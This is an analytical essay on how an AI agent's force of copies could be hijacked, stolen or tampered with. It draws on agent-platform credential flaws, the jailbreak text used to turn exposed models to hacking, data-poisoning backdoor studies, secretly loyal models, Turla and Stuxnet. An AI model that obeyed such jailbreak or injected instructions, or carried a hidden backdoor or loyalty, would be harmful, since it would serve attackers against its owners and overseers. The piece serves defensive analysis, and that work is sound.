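If Agent B's thousand copies all share one role, one stolen set of credentials exposes all of them. If B divides them into ten equal groups with separate roles, the same theft exposes a hundred, and the attacker has to succeed nine more times to get the rest. But copies in different groups can't use each other's files and tools as freely, and B has more credentials to manage. The division also fails if one central system issues all the credentials and the attacker takes over that system.

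Owners end up sharing control so widely partly because it is convenient. Unit 42 describes a starter toolkit for AgentCore that can automatically create an agent's role, memory store and code storage. Researchers found the same weakness on Google's AI platform. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

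In a third case, the attacker could act with a person's authority. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* describes a flaw in ServiceNow's business software that let an attacker impersonate an administrator and run AI agents with that administrator's privileges. The attacker could then tell the agents to create hidden accounts, copy out data and override security controls.

Official advice and new products are moving towards separate identities for agents. *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* (Cunningham, 2026) summarises interim guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which recommends giving agents distinct identities, limiting their permissions and monitoring what they do. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that AWS previewed a system of identities for individual agents in December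 2026. Separate identities help only if their permissions are narrow, since copies that all have the same broad permissions would be as exposed as before.

### Taking the machines, or the use of them

An attacker who seizes the machines gets the processors, any equipment they control, and any weights or keys stored on them. It may not want the owner's agent, since it can erase the agent and run its own. Seizing the machines is also the only hijacking route that can give the attacker the weights directly, in which case the hijacking includes a theft.

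An attacker who seizes a single machine may also be able to copy its design. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had misled the drone with false navigation signals, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The United States lost control of only that drone, but Iran refused to return it and later displayed aircraft that it said were copies.

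More often, attackers leave a machine where it is and take over its use. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI-based tool that searches the internet for publicly accessible AI models and uses them. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the tool instructs a captured model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model may take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and has about 74 tools, including some for controlling a network of infected computers.

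Many commercial models would refuse such work, so the operators added text meant to prevent refusals. One part describes reading passwords and keys as ordinary software development. Another casts the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, who would regard any refusal as a betrayal.

An attacker who hijacks running copies gains computing power and the model's abilities at the owner's expense. The attacker also gains anonymity and avoids an AI company's account bans. The owner keeps the weights and the machine but has less processing power for its own work.

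Symantec's evidence shows what the operators intended to do, but not that they completed a takeover. The researchers set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service, and the operators sent it their entire set of instructions, which it recorded but did not run. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 external requests during the monitoring period, mostly from people looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, so the tool's operators had considerable competition.

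F5 reports that in January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. The count doesn't show how powerful the servers were. Because Ollama runs on ordinary computers, many of the servers would probably add little to a force that needs high-end processors.

A server's operator can also take command of agents that connect to it. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reproduces a warning from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, about another decoy. Someone found the decoy, mistook it for a real AI model and included it in an offer of "free" models. A user's coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it a working session, including the history, the results of file commands and a list of the tools on the user's computer. The decoy gave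 the agent no orders, but a malicious operator could have.

If a force's lightweight copies got all their decisions from a central model, an attacker who seized the central server could direct every copy in the field without touching any of them. This dependence is also a risk for a hijacker who borrows a stranger's model, because the owner may be watching and can send back bad plans.

### How Russian hackers took over an Iranian operation

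The best-documented case of one hacking group hijacking another involves Turla, which American authorities identified in 2023 as a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. Its victims included OilRig, a group that security companies link to the Iranian government. Britain's NCSC and America's NSA described the case in a joint advisory in October 2019.

Turla began by getting hold of two Iranian implants, Neuron and Nautilus, which are programs that sit on a victim's computer and wait for orders. Turla tested them on networks where it already had its own implant, Snake, and then used them against new victims, mostly in the Middle East. At this stage Turla had only stolen tools, and the Iranians still had their own copies.

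Turla also took control of implants the Iranians had already installed. On some victims' computers, the implant was installed from an internet address linked to the Iranians and later used from addresses linked to Turla. To control the implants, Turla must have had the right cryptographic keys, and it probably had the Iranians' control software as well.

But Turla scanned the internet for Iranian backdoors, which led the two agencies to infer that it knew a good deal about the tools but only partly knew where the Iranians had deployed them. A hijacker therefore needs to know where the copies are, as well as having the keys to them. Searching for the copies takes time and gives the owner a chance to notice.

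Turla got around part of this problem by entering the Iranians' control system. It used the control panels of an implant called Poison Frog to order victims' computers to download Turla's tools. Symantec published its account a few months before the two agencies published theirs. It had seen Poison Frog's control network deliver one of those tools to a computer in a Middle Eastern government's network in January 2018.

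Turla also copied files from the Iranians' machines, including lists of active victims, passwords for the Iranian infrastructure, and the code needed to build new versions of Neuron. With that code, it no longer depended on the Iranian control system.

The two agencies said the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of what was happening. British officials said that Turla had used Iranian tools and infrastructure to break into organisations in at least twenty countries over eighteen months. For some of that time, both groups could use the same implants. If the Iranians had discovered the intrusion and changed every key, they would have regained sole control of their implants. But Turla would still have been inside the victims' networks, because it had used the Iranians' access to install its own tools.

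A copy of an AI agent might notice that an order doesn't fit its owner's goals and ask for confirmation through another channel, unlike an implant, which is a simple program that runs commands from anyone with the right key. No comparable case shows whether this would stop a skilled impostor. Owners might also not want it, since copies that question strange orders could refuse genuine ones in an emergency.

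Turla has both carried out this kind of takeover and been the target of one. In May 2023 the FBI announced that it had worked out how Turla's Snake implants communicate and had built a tool to communicate with them. The FBI took control of the implants on American victims' computers just long enough to destroy them, using the tool to send a command that made them overwrite their own vital components.

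### How long command lasts

Known takeovers have lasted from days to years. Microsoft and the telecommunications company Lumen reported in December 2024 that Turla had entered the control servers of a hacking group based in Pakistan in late 2022. Over the next two years, Turla extended its access to 33 such servers, used some of them to put its tools into Afghan government networks, and moved on to the Pakistani operators' own computers. It could stay for so long because it was spying, which gave the owners few signs that anything was wrong.

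*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009) describes a much shorter takeover. Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took command of Torpig, a network of infected computers that stole bank details. The computers looked for orders at a changing list of web addresses, so the researchers worked out which addresses would come next and registered them before the criminals did. For ten days the computers reported to the researchers, who observed more than 180,000 infections and collected almost 70 gigabytes of data.

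The criminals got their network back because they had another way to reach it. They used Mebroot, the separate program that had installed Torpig, to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated its addresses differently. An owner with a spare command channel that doesn't depend on the hijacked one has a good chance of ending a takeover quickly.

The operators of Emotet, another criminal network, had a harder time. In January 2021 police from several countries took over hundreds of its servers, which gave them command of its infected computers. The police then sent out an update that removed Emotet from those computers in April. The operators returned in November, but they had to build a new force with help from another criminal network, Trickbot.

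These cases come from spies, criminals and researchers, and the longest takeovers are probably under-represented, because people only write about the ones that are discovered. An AI agent that checked its own copies continuously might notice a takeover much sooner than the Iranians did, but its rival could do a great deal of damage in a few hours.

### How an owner gets its copies back

The quickest remedy is to revoke the credentials the hijacker is using. Temporary credentials help because they expire on their own, within hours in the AgentCorruption research. F5 notes that when ServiceNow addressed its flaw in October 2025, it replaced the credentials involved and removed the problematic agent from default installations.

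If many copies share the same credentials, cancelling those credentials also cuts off the copies that weren't hijacked. The owner then has to deliver new credentials over a channel that the hijacker can't read. The owner also has to find any other way in that the attacker made in the meantime, such as the hidden accounts that ServiceNow's flaw would have allowed.

Restarting copies from clean weights removes the instructions an attacker has fed into their current work. This is most useful against prompt injection, which usually leaves the weights unchanged. Altered memory or weights can outlast a restart, however. A restarted copy also has the same weaknesses as before, so it may follow the same instructions again if it returns to the same poisoned web page. The owner therefore has to block the source of the attack before restarting any copies.

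Cutting the power stops a copy no matter what it believes or who is giving it orders. But the owner must still control the power supply, which it won't if the attacker has seized the building or if the copies run on a rival's network. The owner may also be unable to reach the switch on a distant drone or ship. While a shutdown lasts, the owner loses the use of those copies, just as if an attacker had destroyed them. Disconnecting the copies from the network is a milder step that cuts off the hijacker and preserves evidence of what happened, but a copy that can work alone may keep following its last orders.

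In December 2015 attackers hijacked the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The American and Ukrainian governments later identified the attackers as Russian. The companies couldn't rely on their control systems, so they sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged some of the control equipment, and the companies had to do part of their work manually for months.

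Ukraine recovered so quickly because its older equipment still had manual controls and its engineers knew how to use them. An AI agent that directs all its machines through software may have no manual fallback. It could instead keep a small group of copies on separate machines, under separate credentials, with the authority to shut down or restart the others. That group would also be worth hijacking, so the owner would have to give it few tasks and let it read as little outside material as possible.

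### Can an attacker be fast, forceful and in control?

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hijackers face a trade-off that no amount of skill can remove. He treats hacking as a form of subversion because it secretly turns a rival's own systems against it. The attacker wants speed (little time between starting and having an effect), intensity (a large effect), and control over the systems it enters and over what happens as a result. Increasing one of these tends to reduce the others.

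An attacker that hijacks running copies is working inside a system that somebody else designed and can change. If it hurries, it learns less about the system, so it makes mistakes or achieves little. If it aims for a large effect, it has to reach more of the system, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to discover it, after which the owner can shut it out.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all of them. The 2015 blackout was carefully controlled, but the attackers spent months inside the companies' networks to cut power for a few hours. NotPetya spread quickly and did enormous damage, but its makers couldn't confine it to Ukraine.

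AI attackers will probably be able to move faster than human ones. Much of the delay comes from studying an unfamiliar system and writing programs for it. Agents can do a lot of that work quickly and on many targets at once, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025.

How uniform the target is may matter even more than the attacker's skill. Ukraine's electricity companies had different equipment and layouts, so attackers had to study each one. They would need to study a force of identical copies under a single control system only once, and a rival that has stolen the weights can do much of that work unseen. An attack on such a force could therefore be both fast and large. The AgentCorruption research suggests this on a small scale, since one message gave the attacker a way to reach every agent in the same account and region.

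Control is harder to improve. A hijacker that leaves the hijacked copies at their usual tasks may stay hidden, but it gains little from them except information. If it turns them against their owner, the owner has a strong reason to cancel their credentials or cut their power. A faster attacker can do more before that happens, but a defending agent can also respond faster than a human security team.

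Giving a hijacked model more freedom to act can also reduce the attacker's control. The operators of the tool that Symantec caught had automated nearly everything, and this automation sent their full instructions to a decoy. A human might have checked the target first and become suspicious, though a more capable agent might have too.

AI probably weakens Maschmeyer's trade-off most for an attacker that needs to command the copies only briefly. A rival that wants to use B's copies for an hour, at a time it chooses, can prepare in secret and accept losing them afterwards. A rival that wants to add them to its own forces for a long war has to stop B from cancelling their access, restarting them or switching them off, and breaking in faster does little to help with that.

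## What does tampering do to a force that its owner still trusts?

Tampering leaves the owner with as many copies and machines as before, but fewer of them are reliable than the owner thinks. Because the owner keeps giving the force orders and relying on its work, a planted fault can spread into code, estimates and decisions before anyone suspects it. The attacker gains no forces, but it can exploit the fault later if the owner hasn't removed it by then.

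### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering attacks into sabotage, which lowers a model's abilities, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. A sabotaged agent might reason badly, misjudge its own situation or need more computing power for the same work. A subverted agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the attacker under some conditions.

Suppose agent A tampers with all thousand of agent B's copies. If the sabotage cuts each copy's output by a fifth, B has the output of about eight hundred copies but plans as if it had a thousand. If A plants a backdoor instead, B has a thousand working copies on most days but may have none on the day A triggers it.

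Sabotage is easier to notice because ordinary performance tests reveal a loss of ability. Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage was unlikely when they wrote, since AI was not yet central to making or operating weapons, but they considered it plausible that states would try it once AI became central. AI already has that role where an AI agent commands forces.

Subversion can be as simple as a systematic bias that slants a model's answers in one direction, for instance towards the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Biased models already exist, and an evaluator can find a political slant by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, because the slant recurs. Removing it is harder, since a leading model learns from trillions of tokens and nobody can easily trace a slant to particular ones. For a military force, biased estimates would matter more than political bias. Banerjee and Aarne mention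 intelligence systems that consistently underrate an adversary. An owner can't look up the adversary's true strength, so it would struggle to catch that bias.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone with a backdoor. It works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, and then fails to attack whatever carries it. They also report a real backdoor from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text left R1 with a weakness that let users get round its safeguards.

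A full secret loyalty, in which a model looks for ways to help the attacker in many kinds of situations, is still only predicted. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone, but might acquire them soon. Researchers have built narrower versions in the laboratory.

### Where corruption gets in, and how far it spreads

An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, the finished weights, or the things a copy depends on while it works. Which of these the attacker corrupts largely determines how many copies the attack affects.

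| Where the corruption enters | Which copies it reaches | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data for initial training | Every copy of the model, and possibly of later models built from it | Training again without the poisoned data; clean later training sometimes works |
| Data for later training | Every copy of that version | Returning to the version before it |
| The finished weights | Every copy that loads the altered file | Reloading a file the owner has verified |
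| Memory and reference documents | Copies that read them | Deleting the false entries |
| Tools | Copies that use them | Replacing the tool |
| Serving software, which runs the model and passes it its standing instructions | Every copy on that system | Reinstalling the software |

Outsiders can try to poison the initial training data, because developers collect much of it from the public web. But they can't control whether the poisoned text gets past the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Data for later training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, unless the model learns from its users' ratings, since any user can give misleading ones. An insider can also learn how the filters work.

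Crude damage to the finished weights leaves obvious traces. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the approved one.

Tampering with memory or reference documents affects fewer copies but takes little effort. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an experiment in which planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. If B's copies share one library of reports about A, a few false reports could mislead all of them without any change to their weights.

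B trains the model once and then copies it, so if A poisons the training data or swaps a file before the copying, the change reaches all thousand copies, including any that B holds in reserve. A doesn't have to break into any of them. Dividing the copies into ten groups with separate credentials limits a hijacker to a hundred copies, but it doesn't protect against this tampering, because all ten groups run the same weights. B could protect part of its force by running a second model trained separately on different data, though it would have to pay for both.

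Tampering saves effort in the same way in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario about a poisoned coding agent. Chinese intelligence there has spent years planting flaws in thousands of separate programs. Each flaw took separate work and might be fixed at any time. Corrupting the one agent that writes everyone's code achieves more than all those flaws combined. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, partly because criminals can make more money from ransom or from selling stolen weights.

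### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

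The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They matched the amount of training text to each size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, but gave some of the smaller models half or double that. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. These taught the model to write normally until it met a trigger phrase and then to produce gibberish. They chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it without further training.

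250 documents were enough to create the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Those models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text didn't protect them. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

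If this holds for leading models, training on more data won't make an owner safer, because the attacker would still need only 250 documents and would have more places to put them.

The number supports only limited conclusions. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. Learning to produce gibberish is presumably much easier than learning to write subtly flawed code for only one customer. The largest model tested was also far smaller than leading models. The team didn't put these models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove a backdoor. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

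### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, which on a real machine would turn tampering into hijacking.

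The backdoor survived. The team gave each agent 32 tries at every test task and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. When the trigger was something that could turn up naturally in the victim's own files, the attack succeeded on 93 per cent of tasks with the largest agent, 52 per cent with the middle one and 13 per cent with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the attack succeeded on only about 10 per cent of tasks with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests of ability.

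This took far more poison than the gibberish did. A tenth of a per cent of that training set is roughly half a million documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent obeyed the rare trigger on 1.4 per cent of tasks, in a single training run. But the same amount of poison worked better on larger models. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the computing power to test one.

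Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got an apparently opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted backdoors in models of up to 8 billion parameters during the first stage of post-training, and a clean second stage reduced the backdoors' success almost to zero. But when they poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked, even in a set-up where poisoning either stage alone had little effect. An owner who checked each stage separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a corrupted agent.

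The two results may differ because the clean training covered different things. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the clean training that followed taught it to refuse them. Hu and colleagues mostly taught their agents to follow instructions and use a computer, which did little to make them unlearn one particular command. If so, clean training removes a backdoor when it happens to exercise the corrupted behaviour, and an owner who doesn't know about the backdoor can't plan for that.

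Vulnerability also varies between model families. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeat of an earlier attack on agents. Qwen models resisted light poisoning better than Llama models, but neither family was safer under all conditions. A success rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a different agent.

### The research on secret loyalties

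A backdoor does what the attacker planned in advance, while a secretly loyal agent could work out for itself what would help the attacker. Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that secret loyalty deserves research of its own in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They call the person, company or state that the model secretly serves its "principal".

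Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties on two scales. The first is when the loyalty operates, which ranges from only when a fixed trigger appears to whenever the model sees an opportunity. The second is what the model does, which ranges from a single action chosen beforehand to whatever it judges most useful. An ordinary backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales.

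Kwon and colleagues point out that people can already train small secret loyalties into openly available models. They also mention a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The model was Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and in July 2025 it looked up what Musk had said. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and there is no public evidence that anyone planted it, so the case only illustrates what a loyalty might look like from outside.

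The laboratory evidence is stronger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Questioning the models from outside rarely revealed this loyalty, although checking the training data did turn up planted examples.

These models favoured someone in certain conversations. That is a long way from planning on a principal's behalf, as *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out about similar experiments. The agenda that Kwon and colleagues propose is partly a way to find out how wide the gap is. They want researchers to:

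- build models with secret loyalties of various kinds for others to study
- test how well existing defences work on them
- find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical
- check whether the systems that monitor models can carry backdoors too
- learn to detect a loyalty after training and remove it.

Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), sets out the conditions necessary for a secretly loyal AI to do catastrophic harm. Training would have to produce the intended loyalty rather than a broader, more conspicuous trait, such as a general liking for dictators. The model would also have to hide its loyalty and be capable and well placed enough to matter. Banerjee thinks developers' methods already meet the first condition or nearly do, and is least sure about whether a model could hide its loyalty.

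On this account, the danger becomes serious when AI systems can do AI research, because a model loyal to the attacker could train its successors to be loyal too, without the attacker's further help. If A corrupts B once, and B's corrupted copies then choose the training data for B's next version, replacing the old copies with new ones doesn't get rid of the problem.

A loyalty that an attacker plants in a model has to survive later training. If the attacker plants it nine months into a year of training, it has to last through the remaining three months and the updates developers make after release. Banerjee expects attackers to have trouble with this.

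### What the defender controls

The owner runs the training, can keep a record of every version, and can inspect the result after the attacker has acted. Souly and colleagues note that in data poisoning, the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model.

According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the owner would have a strong advantage if it kept a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audited the finished model, and prevented anyone from swapping out the model in use or its standing instructions. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that AI companies were doing only the audits. It also thought that truly catastrophic attacks would need much more capable AI than existed then, which would give companies some time to adopt the other two measures.

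An owner can compare a model with its earlier saved versions. If somebody damages the weights directly, the model's error rate jumps from one saved version to the next. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes when the file does, so it can reveal a swap. But a matching checksum proves only that the copies are running the file the owner approved, and that file may already contain a backdoor. Finding a backdoor in what changed between two versions is harder. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) addresses that problem.

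An owner can also check its agents' actions without knowing whether the agents are sound. Hu and colleagues recommend this because no one can guarantee clean data, but a corrupted agent still has to act to do harm. The owner can give each copy few permissions and require approval for risky commands. These measures work against any cause of bad behaviour, but they slow the force down, and a force under attack may not be able to wait for approvals.

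Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI systems that develop bad goals by accident. One reason is that a single attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies can check each other's work. Another is that auditors can test for loyalty to particular people or states, and Banerjee counts only about 25 that deserve high priority. An owner who catches an attacker can also act to prevent another attempt.

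Some of these advantages carry over better than others to a contest between two agents. B has very few suspects, chiefly A. Shutting A out is harder, because B can't dismiss or prosecute a hostile power. Cross-checking fails if B can use only its own copies, since they would all have the same fault. B would need an independently trained model as an inspector, and that model might be much weaker than B. Banerjee sees a similar problem among companies, and thinks it more likely than not that one of them will pull far ahead of the rest.

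### Repairing a corrupted force

How much an owner loses by restoring a clean version depends on when the fault entered. Suppose A poisoned some of B's later training in March. B can restore the February version and lose only what the model has learned since. If the poison was in the initial training data, every version of that model may contain it, and B has to use an older model or train a new one. Either way, checking the corrupted copies' past work may take longer than replacing them.

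If B knows that something is wrong but not what, it must either keep using copies that might fail or stand down copies that might be sound. Iran seems to have faced a similar choice with its centrifuges.

### Stuxnet: damage behind normal readings

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the systems controlling the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that the worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts that damaged them, while the control panel hid the change in speed.

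An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves on six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant and took over the monitoring system. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, suggests that this could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

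The operators of Iran's centrifuges had no reason to doubt readings that looked normal. The centrifuges also often broke on their own, so extra breakages had an innocent explanation. AI agents make ordinary mistakes too, and a saboteur who stayed within the usual error rate would be just as hard to notice. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the poisoned coding agent adds so few bugs that its work still looks like normal AI-written software. An owner therefore needs a measure of its force's performance that doesn't come from the force itself.

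The frequent breakages also make it hard to say how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they would have expected from normal wear. They called their assessment preliminary and named Stuxnet as a possible cause. Ten months later, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated more firmly that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges and to Iran turning off many more.

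Sources also disagree about what share of the plant this was. Axelrod and Iliev give 1,000 out of 5,000, or a fifth. The Christian Science Monitor, drawing on international inspectors' reports, gives a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, which would make the share about 12 per cent. The lower total probably counts only the machines that were running.

Axelrod and Iliev report that Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, and they estimate that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. The effect was modest for such a sophisticated attack, probably partly because the attackers needed secrecy and wrecking most of the plant at once would have given them away. Iran also lost output by turning off machines itself, though it isn't clear how many it turned off as a precaution.

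### When to use a hidden weakness

An attacker with a hidden way into a rival's systems has to decide when to use it, knowing that using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev compare this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy, and they built a mathematical model of the choice. It has three main ingredients:

- Stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the capability now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often higher ones tend to occur, but not when they will.
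- Stealth (S) is the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it unused.

The attacker's best policy is to set a threshold and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. With a low threshold the attacker uses it often, but may have lost it by the time something important happens. With a high threshold the attacker may wait so long that the target fixes the weakness first. The value of the capability is

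V = (q × G) / (1 − wP + q × w × (P − S))

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, so that they are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. Let w be 0.9, persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.4, which means that using the capability halves its chance of lasting another year. Axelrod and Iliev's figures for each threshold are:

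| Use it when the stakes are at least | Value of the capability |
|---|---|
| 1 (every year) | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.94 |

The attacker does best by waiting for a 3 or higher. If stealth were also 0.8, using the capability would carry no extra risk, so the attacker should use it every year. If persistence were only 0.1 and stealth 0.05, the attacker should also use the capability at once, because it would probably lose the capability anyway. Rare but very high stakes favour waiting. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4 as before, then by the formula the attacker should wait for at least an 8 (a roll of 4 or higher).

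Stuxnet had comparatively good stealth but probably poor persistence, because it relied on four undisclosed software flaws that somebody might have fixed at any time. The stakes were also high. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a capability quickly, and the attackers apparently did.

Slow sabotage of an AI agent's work would have similar properties, so A would have little reason to delay it. A backdoor that stops all of B's copies at once is different, because B would almost certainly notice its use. If A expects the backdoor to last for years, A should save it for a war. B can lower the backdoor's persistence by retraining and inspecting its copies often, which makes waiting less attractive to A. But the model implies that A would then use the backdoor sooner, over something less important.

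It is uncertain how long a backdoor would last. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on web browsers in which other people independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of several hundred known flaws over three years. A capability built on one of those flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. But AI developers replace their models much more often than every three years, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a backdoor survives later training.

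The model also assumes that this year's stakes don't depend on last year's, though Axelrod and Iliev accept that this doesn't suit very short periods, such as the days of a crisis. Another assumption is that the attacker can estimate stealth and persistence. Persistence would be especially hard for a tamperer to estimate, because A can't see whether B's latest round of training removed the backdoor, and testing the trigger on one of B's copies could reveal the backdoor to B.

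## How far does each method move the balance of forces?

Hijacking a copy moves the balance about twice as far as destroying one, because the attacker gains the copy that the owner loses. Theft can move it further than either, but only if the thief has a worse model of its own and enough hardware to run the stolen one. Tampering moves the balance only when the fault takes effect.

### A simple model of usable force

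Nobody has measured the strength of a force of AI agents, so the model used here is an illustration with invented numbers. A side's usable force is

F = N × Q × S

where N is the number of copies its hardware can run, Q is the quality of each copy (how much useful work it does compared with a standard copy) and S is the share of those copies that obey it.

Attacker A runs 100 copies of quality 1, so its force is 100. Owner B runs 100 copies of quality 2, so its force is 200. At first, all the copies obey.

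| What A does | A's force | B's force | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Destroys 20 of B's copies and their hardware | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Hijacks 20 of B's copies with their hardware | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| Steals B's weights and runs them on all its own hardware | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Steals B's weights, but only half its hardware can run them | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Tampers with 20 copies, before the fault takes effect | 100 | 200 (apparent) | 100 (apparent) |
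| The 20 corrupted copies fail when B needs them | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| The 20 corrupted copies change sides | 140 | 160 | 20 |

Destroying one of B's copies takes 2 from B. Hijacking it also gives 2 to A, so B's lead shrinks by 4. If b is the quality of B's copies and A hijacks h of them, B's lead shrinks by

h × b × (1 + f)

where f is how useful the copies are to A compared with how useful they were to B. When f is 1, hijacking moves the balance exactly twice as far as destruction, and when f is 0 it does no better. A hijacker that has to write its orders in advance, or that leaves the copies at their old tasks to stay hidden, will get something in between.

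Theft leaves B's force alone. If a is the quality of A's own copies and A's hardware can run m copies of the stolen model in their place, A gains

m × (b − a)

In the example, the theft adds 100 × (2 − 1), or 100, to A's force. A would have to hijack 25 copies to shift the balance by the same amount, which would leave each side with a force of 150. If the two models were equally good, the theft would add nothing to A's force.

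Now suppose A has hardware for only 10 copies. Stealing the weights raises its force from 10 to 20. Hijacking 20 of B's copies instead raises it to 50 and takes 40 from B. So theft helps most when the attacker has plenty of hardware and a poor model, while an attacker with little hardware does better by hijacking, if it can.

### Who has the hardware to use a stolen model?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But Chinese companies are also short of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This ratio is close to the case of 10 copies against 100, in which theft gains A very little.

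A state could change this by pooling its companies' hardware. Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that China would keep about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power through 2027 and move it towards a single national effort. Dean expected the two or three largest AI companies to have 15 to 20 per cent each. On those figures, the national effort would have 60 to 80 per cent as much hardware as one of these companies, and stealing the weights would gain it 60 to 80 in the model instead of 10. The forecast dates from April 2025, and the calculation assumes that China would use all that hardware to run the stolen model.

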